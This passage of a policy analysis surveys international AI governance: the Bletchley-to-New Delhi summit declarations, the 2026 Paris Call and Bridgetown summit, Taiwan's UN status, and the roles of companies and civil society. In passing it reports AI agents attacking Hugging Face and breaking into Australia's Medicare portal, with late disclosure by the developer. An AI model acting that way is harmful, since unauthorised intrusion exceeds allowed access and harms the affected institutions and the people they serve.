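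The other complaint is that domestic rules are voluntary and export controls cannot make up for that. Export controls determine who may use a model or buy a chip, but it would take a binding domestic rule to stop an American company from running an unsafe agent in California that reaches a server in Canberra.

Australia is slightly better placed than most affected states because it signed the San Francisco Declaration, so it could ask the planned working group on security to take up incident notification. The United States would be free to refuse, and countries outside the coalition could not make the request there.

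## Summit declarations from Bletchley Park to Bridgetown

Countries outside the American coalitions can still meet the United States, its AI companies and sometimes China at summits. Since 2023, four summits in one series have issued declarations on AI, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In November 2026, France held a separate meeting that produced the Paris Call. Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held another in Bridgetown. None of the texts is legally binding.

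### Why governments use summits

The host of a summit decides whom to invite and what to discuss. No charter gives other governments a right to attend, so the host can leave out a state that might prevent agreement. Even in a group with fixed membership, the host has some control over who attends. In November 2025, Donald Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa, a G20 member, to the group's 2026 summit in Miami. A host can also seat company executives beside heads of government and ask both to sign the same text.

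Unlike a treaty, a declaration needs no ratification, so leaders can approve it at the summit. But nobody can enforce it, and a summit usually leaves no permanent staff to follow up.

Refusing to sign is also more visible at a summit. In the General Assembly, a government can avoid taking a position by not voting, as many did when the Assembly appointed the UN's AI panel. A summit host publishes a list of signatories, and journalists look for the missing names. This puts some pressure on governments to sign, but it gives the most important guests influence over the wording, since few hosts want to announce a declaration without them.

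### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, the summit aimed to strengthen the science of frontier risk, give leading companies a place to present their safety frameworks, and build cooperation on risks likely to cross borders. The first aim led to the International AI Safety Report, a research review written by experts under Yoshua Bengio.

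Sunak invited China despite objections from members of his own party, including former prime minister Liz Truss. He argued that a serious strategy had to include all the leading AI powers, or at least try to. China sent a vice minister of science and technology and signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, 26 other countries and the EU. The declaration stated that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

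On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies to agree on plans for testing new models. China, which had helped to describe the danger, was not part of that group.

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, partly online. China was absent from the leaders' session. It joined the ministers' meeting the next day but did not endorse the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU supported. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made separate promises, among them not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

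### Paris and New Delhi

France and India hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. About 100 countries took part. CFJC Today's *AI shouldn’t only benefit ultra-wealthy ‘oligarchs,’ Trudeau tells global AI summit* contrasts the summit's broad agenda with the earlier meetings' focus on risk.

France had its own reasons for changing the subject. The United States planned to make cloud computing companies report foreign customers who train powerful models. A French commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign AI development, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). President Emmanuel Macron wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China. A government with these worries might reasonably suspect that strict rules for frontier models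 would mainly protect the leading companies.

The summit's statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its signatories, has six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- environmental sustainability
- international coordination

The statement's short paragraph on trust and safety praises the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and notes the promises companies made there, but the statement contains no new promises about frontier models. It also mentions the upcoming 2025 World AI Conference, where, five months later, China proposed WAICO.

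The published list of signatories contains 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, although several news reports counted 61 countries. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

The Americans gave their reasons mainly in Vice President JD Vance's speech. TRT Global's *61 pays s'engagent pour une IA "ouverte", "inclusive" et "éthique"* reports his warning that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Jackson (2025), in *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, adds that he was unwilling to cooperate with China. She also interprets the refusal as connected to the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programs, since the statement promised "inclusive" AI. The statement regulated nothing, so Vance was objecting to the direction of European policy more than to any duty the United States would have accepted by signing.

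Britain had almost the opposite complaint. Its government told the BBC that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The prime minister's spokesman said that Britain joined only initiatives that served its national interest and could not agree to every part of this one. A minister denied that Britain was siding with Washington, and the spokesman said he did not know why the Americans had refused. Jackson points out that Britain's AI plan, published a month earlier, scarcely mentioned safety. This makes the government's explanation a little less convincing, though a government can care about national security without wanting to regulate companies.

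Macron's reply reflected the host's mixed aims. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, he insisted that AI needed rules and a "framework of trust", and he also announced €109 billion in private investment for France.

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country, in New Delhi in February 2026. Tens of thousands of people attended over five days. Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit* reports that 86 countries and two international organizations signed the declaration. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* notes that the United States signed this time. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that the declaration listed voluntary initiatives but contained no concrete commitments to regulate, and that critics said it was too generic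 to protect the public. Because the declaration required so little, the United States could sign it and still oppose global governance of AI.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Signed | Signed | Risks of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 states and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
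| Paris, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Signed | Access, jobs, energy and trust |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 states and two organizations | Signed | Signed | Shared benefits of AI |

In just over two years, the number of states signing tripled, and frontier risk went from the main subject to one of many. Inviting more countries probably contributed to the change, because those without frontier AI developers wanted to discuss access. But French policy and a new American president also mattered, and four summits are too few to separate these causes.

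### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The risks of frontier AI again became a central subject of summit diplomacy after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a two-page text called *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The campaign spread through leaders' personal messages, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed to join within ten minutes of hearing from Støre.

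According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the text calls for companies to carry out mandatory testing before deployment and to allow evaluations by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. It also calls for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious proposal is for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Carney had separately proposed a "technology stability" board.

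The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. By November, 32 states and the Commission supported the text, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list. The governments pressing hardest for controls mostly use advanced AI and do not host its leading developers, the Wall Street Journal reported.

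### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Macron wanted the developers to sign too. On 9 November 2026, he brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to follow up on a June meeting between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit. The meeting produced a declaration that the French presidency described as the first to contain companies' commitments to an international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That description is questionable because companies had already made promises in Seoul in 2024, although those were in a separate text for companies alone.

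English accounts call the declaration the Paris Call for "AI Safety", "AI Security" or both. Canada used "AI safety and security". The French word *sécurité* can mean protection from accidents or from attackers, and the declaration covers both.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments, based on a statement from the Élysée, the French president's office. The commitments fall into three groups.

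Governments, developers and researchers are to build a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of advanced models, especially cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. A small country without a testing laboratory could then read these results, but not the sensitive ones, which may be the ones it most needs.

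Signatories promise to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. They will also study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

On responsibility, developers promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate them, to strengthen internal supervision, and to be able to interrupt a model's operation. Policymakers promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

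These commitments address several problems from the Medicare case, and OpenAI signed the Call. A working interruption mechanism could have limited the damage if somebody had been watching the agent, and with clear liability rules, Australia would know whom to pursue. But no deadline for reporting an incident appears in published accounts of the Call, so a company could warn an affected government as late as OpenAI did and still claim to support early warning.

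Enforcement is also missing. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's statement contains no timetable or penalties. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow "some" independent testing of their models, which leaves open how much a tester may see.

### Who signed and who only attended

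NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, names the initial signatories:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

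The leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part in the meeting, as did the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but their four governments did not sign that day. Representatives of the UN and the OECD also attended. Macron wrote afterward that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

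Some companies went further than their home states. Three signatories are among the largest American developers, while Sakana AI is based in Tokyo and Synthesia in London. According to BetaKit, Google, Meta and the Chinese government had not signed either.

The governments that held back said little about why. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to supervising models, which suggests that she did not want to adopt another government's rules. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) recorded in April that Macron supported her wish to host an AI summit in Japan. Trump's opposition to international control of AI probably explains the American position. Accounts of the meeting give no reason for Sierra Leone's decision.

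The list of states may have grown quickly. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said shortly before the Bridgetown summit that 17 states and 10 developers had endorsed the Call. In a video message to the summit, Macron put the count at 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. An increase from six is plausible because the two counts are close and the Call was open to new signatures. But press accounts of these statements do not name the additional states, so they do not show whether Japan or Britain has joined.

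The EU's absence is also hard to confirm. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that the list of participants included no official EU representatives. The Élysée's account is consistent with this, since it mentions the UN and the OECD but not the EU. But it does not name all 50 or so participants, so a lower-ranking EU official could have been there. The EU was certainly not among the initial signatories.

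Three of the six states, France, Finland and the Netherlands, are EU members, and the AI Act gives the European Commission, rather than national governments, the power to supervise providers of general-purpose models. They can test models and exchange information, but they cannot change the EU's rules for developers on their own. Von der Leyen had signed the Finnish and Norwegian text in September, so the Commission does not seem to object to such declarations in principle.

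Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets. The governments that control those markets would then enforce what had been a voluntary promise. The initial text is not known to contain such a condition, and imposing one in the EU would again require common legislation.

The Paris Call on trust and security in cyberspace, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched in 2018, gives some idea of how such a text can develop. Governments, companies and civil society groups could all sign it. The United States refused at first and joined in 2021, under a different president. Hundreds of companies supported it, but state-sponsored hacking continued.

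### The network of AI institutes

The Paris Call relies on an existing group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, for much of its technical work. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit to work toward creating it, and launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It adopted its current name in December 2025, after Britain and the United States had taken "safety" out of the names of their own institutes.

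These institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. They were already working together in pairs before the network existed. For example, the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced cooperation between the two countries' institutes and presented it as building on the Bletchley Declaration. The network's ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

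Under the Call, the common evaluation framework is to draw on the network's work. If two institutes use different tests for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a government cannot easily compare their results. Shared methods would solve that, and a developer could take one agreed test instead of several. Members already have some practice with joint testing, having tested two models in ten languages in 2025 to see how well the models' safeguards worked outside English.

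The network cannot order a developer to hand over a model. Each institute depends on its own government's laws or on agreements with companies for access, and developers' cooperation under the Call is voluntary. Only two of the network's ten founding members, Canada and France, were among the Call's six initial state signatories. The American and British institutes work most closely with the leading developers, so a common framework would depend heavily on two governments that had not signed the text proposing it. China was not a founding member of the network, so tests by its institutions would need another route into the framework.

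### Why Barbados and the UN held a summit

António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. It was probably Guterres's last chance as UN Secretary-General to leave his successor a proposal on AI. Gill said the meeting would build on the concern leaders had expressed at the General Assembly and on the two recent calls for control.

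Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier developer, but Mottley has long sought to change international institutions. Her Bridgetown Initiative of 2022 pressed lenders to make finance for climate disasters easier to obtain. In CBC Barbados' *Guterres commends Barbados for punching above its weight globally*, Guterres calls the country a champion of multilateralism. The choice of host also supported his argument that people exposed to AI should help govern it, wherever they live.

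The organizers in Bridgetown planned no negotiated text, which avoided the common risk of a government blocking one. Guterres had just seen the UN climate conference, COP31, end without agreement on an overall outcome.

Advance estimates of attendance, in person and online, ranged from about 150 to more than 250 people. Organizers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, heads of AI institutes, members of the UN's scientific panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organizers left military AI off the agenda, although Guterres used the occasion to repeat his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons.

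### What states without frontier developers asked for

Mottley's requests were unusually concrete. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that she answered yes when asked whether a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have an "off button" to cut access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted the off button to be a condition of sale.

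This claim rests on a state's position as a market for AI, and part of it is technically feasible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block users in one country, much as Anthropic shut off two models for everyone in June. Barbados is probably too small a market to insist on the condition by itself, but Caribbean governments might have more success if they made the demand together.

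An off button also could not reach a model that people had already downloaded to their own computers. Nor would cutting off Barbadian customers stop an agent running in California from attacking a bank in Bridgetown. Mottley's demand for payment fits that case better, and it overlaps with the Paris Call's promise to clarify liability across borders. But the Call refers to "large-scale" harm, and the failure of one bank could be a disaster for Barbados and still look minor to a government in Europe.

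Developing countries also want the means to judge AI for themselves. Gill cited figures from the World Development Report 2026 showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to incidents such as cybersecurity breaches, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team could do little with an alert from abroad. In TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*, Mottley asks for investment in local infrastructure, more diverse data and training for workers, so that countries can develop AI that reflects their own priorities.

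Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN panel, said models performed much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. A model that passes a safety test in English may therefore be less reliable for a user in Haiti. The panel had prepared a paper on the value of testing in local languages. Participants also discussed sharing computer chips within a region, but that remained a proposal.

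Some speakers also wanted AI to spread faster. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, admitted AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but said it needed to reach the global South more quickly. Microsoft sells the infrastructure this would require, but many developing countries also want faster access, because they fear missing AI's benefits at least as much as they fear its harms.

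### Guterres's appeal and what states agreed

At the end of the summit, Guterres and Mottley issued a Call to Action that asks UN members for a multilateral AI risk management framework. Its proposed contents, as Guterres described them, are:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
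- support to help every country apply these

Guterres also wanted governments to report serious incidents across borders. According to WAM, he hoped that comparable assessments and common terms would let different national systems work together without one model for every country. Gill said beforehand that the framework would give each country a structure on which to build its own safety institutions, and would not be a treaty or a regulation.

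Reports differ on how quickly Guterres asked governments to act. dpa-AFX quotes him as asking them to "begin discussions", while Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, citing the news agency AFP, reports that he asked them to draw up the framework within the next year. He appears to have made both requests, which are compatible if talks start soon and finish by November 2027.

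The appeal came from the summit's two hosts, and the states in Bridgetown made no collective agreement. Berliner Zeitung describes the appeal as a political call with no firm financial pledges and reports that it was unclear which governments would formally support it. The newspaper found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Attending the summit did not count as agreement, so the presence of an American diplomat and Chinese experts would show only that both governments were willing to listen.

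Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for a fund to help countries build AI capacity, but the declaration names no donors.

A framework within a year is possible if governments keep it general. They took 11 months to turn their promise of a UN scientific panel and Dialogue into a resolution, but they left the hardest questions for later, and independent oversight of frontier models would be one of them. Talks on the framework could use the consultations already planned around the UN Dialogue in May 2027, but no government has yet given those consultations this task. Guterres said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI.

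### The two November texts

| | Paris Call, 9 November | Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Whose text it is | Initially six states, ten companies and four civil society groups | Guterres and Mottley, as hosts |
| Who may take part | Governments, companies and organizations that choose to sign | All UN members, in the talks it proposes |
| Subject | Misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models | A common basis for AI safety, with help for countries to apply it |
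| What comes next | An evaluation framework, a public repository and a study of a cooperation mechanism; no announced timetable | A framework within a year; no negotiating body assigned |
| Funding | None announced | A proposed fund of about $3 billion; no named donors |

The Paris Call and the Bridgetown proposal both favor independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting, so a government could support both without contradicting itself. The Paris Call can have some effect without further diplomacy because the developers that signed it can start publishing results and opening their models to outside experts now. Outsiders can also hold those companies to a promise they made by name. The Bridgetown proposal would give far more governments a part in writing the rules, but it depends on negotiations that nobody has scheduled, and it does not represent the developers or their home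 states.

The clearest difference in substance is the help for poorer countries. The Paris Call's public repository would be useful to them, but published accounts of the Call mention no money or training. Sierra Leone's health ministry, for example, would need staff who understood the test results before it could decide whether to buy a model. Bridgetown addresses that problem with a fund, but the fund has not yet been set up.

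### The G20 in 2027

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the November meeting in Paris that he would put AI at the forefront of the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027, according to Libnanews. He offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. He wanted to make progress on international standards and to promote the use of AI against cancer and dementia. The medical uses may make the subject more attractive to governments that dislike talking about risk.

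The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Japan, as well as the EU and the African Union, so Britain could seek agreement from governments that had not signed the Paris Call on the day. As chair, Britain will draft the agenda and may invite non-members such as Barbados. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any sentence on oversight. Britain would then have to choose between accepting a weaker text and issuing a separate statement without the countries that objected.

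## Taiwan, companies, civil society and US states

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it is not a UN member and cannot speak or vote on AI in the General Assembly. Barbados can do both, although it has no frontier developer. The companies that build frontier models, the groups that campaign to restrain them and the US states that regulate them also have no vote there, so they have had to look for other ways to take part.

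### Taiwan's claim

Taiwan's claim to a voice rests on its chip production. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. In *Contribua com Taiwan para a Paz e Prosperidade Globais*, published in Observador, Taiwan's foreign minister says the island makes more than 60 percent of the world's semiconductors and 90 percent of the most advanced ones. He was arguing for Taiwan's admission to the UN system, so his figures may be too high, but AI companies clearly depend on Taiwanese production.

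Taiwan's chip production gives it some influence over other governments, though less as production moves abroad. Factories in Arizona, for example, come under American law rather than Taiwan's. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reports that TSMC is investing $265 billion in factories there, and that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has promised tariffs on chips from companies that do not manufacture in the United States.

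### Three readings of resolution 2758

China's nationalist government, the Republic of China, lost a civil war and retreated to Taiwan in 1949, but it kept China's seat at the UN for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971, General Assembly resolution 2758 gave that seat to the People's Republic of China, calling its delegates China's "only legitimate representatives" at the UN. The resolution expelled the delegates of Chiang Kai-shek, the nationalist leader, and does not contain the word "Taiwan".

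Beijing argues that the resolution covers Taiwan even though the text doesn't name it. In *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the Assembly settled who represents all of it. The ministry explains the omission by arguing that the UN accepts representatives only from sovereign states, so the Assembly had no reason to treat the authorities in Taiwan as a separate delegation. It also cites opinions from UN lawyers that describe Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status". A ministry spokeswoman repeated the argument in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan has never been a country and will never be one* (2026).

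Taiwan's government reads UN Resolution 2758 as a decision only about China's seat. UDN's *外交部：2758號決議未提及台灣 聯合國勿配合中國* reports the Taiwanese foreign ministry's position that the resolution neither makes Taiwan part of China nor authorizes Beijing to represent it, and that only Taiwan's elected government can speak for its 23 million people.

The United States agrees with Taipei that Taiwan should participate in international organizations, but has taken no position on its sovereignty since 1979. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025) says the United States supports Taiwan's membership in organizations that do not require statehood and its "meaningful participation" in the others. An American diplomat told the Security Council in April 2025 that resolution 2758 does not rule out such participation, according to Taipei Times (2025). On the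 day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September 2026 summit, which produced their AI dialogue, the State Department said its Taiwan policy "remains unchanged." VOA's *Taiwan envoy sees no shift in US policy after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) notes that neither side's statement afterward mentioned Taiwan.

Taipei has the better case on the wording alone, because the Assembly decided who speaks for China without defining China's territory. But the omission proves less than Taipei suggests. In 1971 both governments claimed to represent all of China, including Taiwan, so the Assembly could choose between them without discussing the island's status. Beijing's best evidence is what the UN has done since. Several parliaments, including those of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, have passed motions against Beijing's interpretation, but they have no authority over the UN Secretariat. The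 German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758*, which also disputes Beijing's interpretation, acknowledges funding from Taiwan's foreign ministry.

Winning the argument would not give Taiwan a UN seat. The Charter reserves membership for states, and the Security Council must recommend each applicant, so China could veto Taiwan's application. The argument matters more for lesser forms of participation, such as observer status or a place at a technical meeting.

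### What Taiwan can attend

Taiwan observed the World Health Organization's annual assembly from 2009 to 2016, when Beijing did not object, but has not returned since. In May 2026, Palau and Paraguay asked the assembly to invite Taiwan, and China and Pakistan spoke against the proposal. The assembly's president then left it off the agenda, as Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA* describes. Palau's health minister said that excluding Taiwan delays the sharing of information about disease. Exclusion could also delay the sharing of information about AI incidents. If an agent broke into hospitals in Taipei and Manila, the Philippines could raise the attack at the UN, but Taiwan would have to ask another government to speak for it.

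Taiwan does ask to be included, and five of its diplomatic allies wrote to UN Secretary-General António Guterres on 18 September 2026 to call for its inclusion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations* (2026). But only a dozen countries recognized Taiwan as of August 2025, and none of them has a leading AI developer.

Individual Taiwanese also face obstacles at the UN. A Taiwanese representative quoted in Okezone's *Sistem PBB Dinilai Harus Mengikutsertakan Taiwan Demi Ciptakan Dunia yang Lebih Aman* (2024) complained that the UN kept Taiwanese passport holders and journalists out of its buildings. A Taiwanese researcher could in theory join the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members serve in a personal capacity. But because the UN treats Taiwan as a province of China, that researcher would presumably take one of the two places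 open to Chinese nationals.

Taiwan can take part more easily in forums whose members are not called states. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory and to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) as an economy, under the name "Chinese Taipei". Even in these forums, the host can make Taiwan's participation difficult. Before the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen, Taiwan asked China for a written guarantee of equal treatment, while Beijing said that Taiwan's attendance depended on the one-China principle and APEC's own rules, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy* (2026). IBC World News' *Taiwan criticises China over treatment during APEC meetings* reports 17 rounds of talks on these arrangements. China kept Taiwan's economics minister out of one meeting in September, but more than 400 Taiwanese officials attended other meetings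 during the year.

Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, represented Taiwan at the APEC summit. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026) reports that AI was on the agenda. Shih could therefore join a discussion of AI among 21 economies, chaired by Xi, although no UN body would have seated him as Taiwan's delegate.

### The separate Pax Silica statement

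Taiwan's closest link to an AI coalition is with Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains. The State Department left Taiwan off its published list of participants for the first summit, in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, later said Taiwan had been "at the table" for discussions on manufacturing and semiconductors, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

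On 27 January 2026, the two sides signed a joint statement endorsing the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration and promising to work "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories", Focus Taiwan reported. The statement did not say whether Taiwan would sign the declaration. American officials have hinted that Taiwan might, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, but it had not done so by late November.

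A separate statement lets Taiwan join the work without requiring the signatories to list it beside themselves as a state. That was probably its purpose, since the declaration creates no legal duties that Taiwan would need to avoid. The arrangement gives Taiwan less say, because it endorses principles that others have already written and agreed on.

Taiwan's companies still influence whether the coalition's plans succeed. *Taiwanese firms waiting to see US commitment before betting on Pax Silica* (2026) reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn was expected to be the main tenant of the planned industrial hub in the Philippines. The head of a Taiwanese business chamber there said firms wanted signed American commitments before investing. If Pax Silica ever made chip sales depend on safety tests, it would need Taiwan's cooperation even more.

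The obvious objection to admitting Taiwan is China's claim to the island. Even if a government rejects that claim, China may refuse to attend or may block the meeting's work. A forum on frontier AI without China would lack one of the two leading home states. Pax Silica can include Taiwan with little difficulty because China was never going to join.

### Executives at the G7 lunch in Évian

Companies have a different basis for their claim because they know how their models work and can switch them off. After an incident, much of the information a government needs, such as the agent's logs and instructions, may exist only on the developer's computers. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion because OpenAI sent an email.

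France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, Salesforce and several startups to a working lunch with G7 leaders at the summit in Évian-les-Bains, held from 15 to 17 June 2026. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. Some of the same companies gained further access to governments later that year through Security Council briefings and the Paris Call.

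Executives could put their views to the leaders at the lunch, but they had no formal part in the summit's decisions. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online that calls for AI systems suited to a user's age. The declarations did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary code and reporting system for AI developers, even though officials had updated its reporting framework in May. It would be hard to trace any of this to what executives said at the lunch. They may have had more effect in private conversations, which leave no public record.

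Events around the summit showed the limits of a company's influence and promises. Anthropic's executives met the leaders within days of the American order that cut off foreign access to its newest models, so the company could not have promised those models to its hosts. The summit also covered the sharing of information about AI incidents, but attending a summit does not oblige a company to look for incidents or report them. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal about two days after the summit ended, and Australia heard nothing from the company until September.

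### The AI for Good Global Commission

On 2 July, two weeks after Évian, Rwandan President Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union, launched a more lasting arrangement, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include national leaders, the heads of UN agencies and company executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The countries represented include Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo.

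Executives are members of this commission, so they do not need an invitation to each meeting. It is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the telecommunication union and UNESCO created in 2010 to promote internet access. The new commission first met on 8 July in Geneva and made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

That is a worthwhile goal, and companies can help with it, but they could also profit from it. People who get online may buy Microsoft's software or Amazon's cloud services, and the data centers that serve them may need Nvidia's chips. This conflict of interest is tolerable while the commission encourages investment, because governments and companies can both gain. The commission's announced priority does not include recommending safety rules. If it began to do so, the conflict would be harder to accept, because some members would be advising on the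 regulation of their own products.

The companies' expertise is a good reason to ask them for evidence, but not to let them decide what the evidence requires. An engineer at Anthropic may know better than any official how often a model ignores instructions, but how much risk the public should accept is a political question, and her employer's revenue depends on the answer. A large developer may also support strict rules because it can afford to comply and a smaller competitor cannot, so a company's request for regulation does not prove that it is acting against its own interests.

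Excluding companies completely would leave governments dependent on whatever the developers chose to publish. It would be better to question executives in public, require documents supporting their claims, and have officials without a financial interest write the rules. International forums can invite executives, but they usually need a national government to compel companies to produce the documents.

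### Civil society at the Geneva Dialogue

Civil society groups claim to speak for people whom governments and companies overlook. They also do research that neither may want to publish. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance admitted them alongside states at its first session in July 2026.

Accreditation lets a group attend, but it does not guarantee a turn to speak. Five coalitions described their experience in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start, but found too few opportunities for governments and other participants to talk directly. They also thought the Dialogue had not adequately represented women and Indigenous peoples.

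Their requests for the 2027 session give some idea of the practical difficulties:

- help with visas, especially for people from developing countries
- more plenary speaking roles for civil society groups from those countries
- confirmation to speakers that they are on the list, and two weeks' notice of changes to panels
- a way for people who cannot attend, or cannot get the floor, to contribute

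These administrative details can decide who is heard. A campaigner from Malawi who learns two days beforehand that she can speak in New York probably can't get a visa in time, while a company with an office in Manhattan can send someone who works there.

The coalitions also asked for binding standards of public accountability and for bans or moratoriums on uses of AI that violate human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring (ranking people by their behavior). They wanted the same restrictions on systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, the demand most relevant to frontier models, and on AI that enables lethal force, although the Dialogue cannot discuss military uses.

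The co-chairs' summary did not list these bans among its areas of convergence. It did list human rights, which the coalitions had stressed, but governments and UN agencies had also raised them. The groups' influence is easier to see in their access to the organizers. Right after the Dialogue, both co-chairs spoke at a meeting that the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and nonprofit groups, held with an Indian research center. According to the initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), participants there asked for more openness about who shapes the Dialogue's agenda.

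Civil society could at least make its case at the Dialogue, whereas governments shut observers out of the drafting group in the Council of Europe's treaty talks. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the Dialogue, because governments had no treaty to draft there and less to protect from outsiders.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

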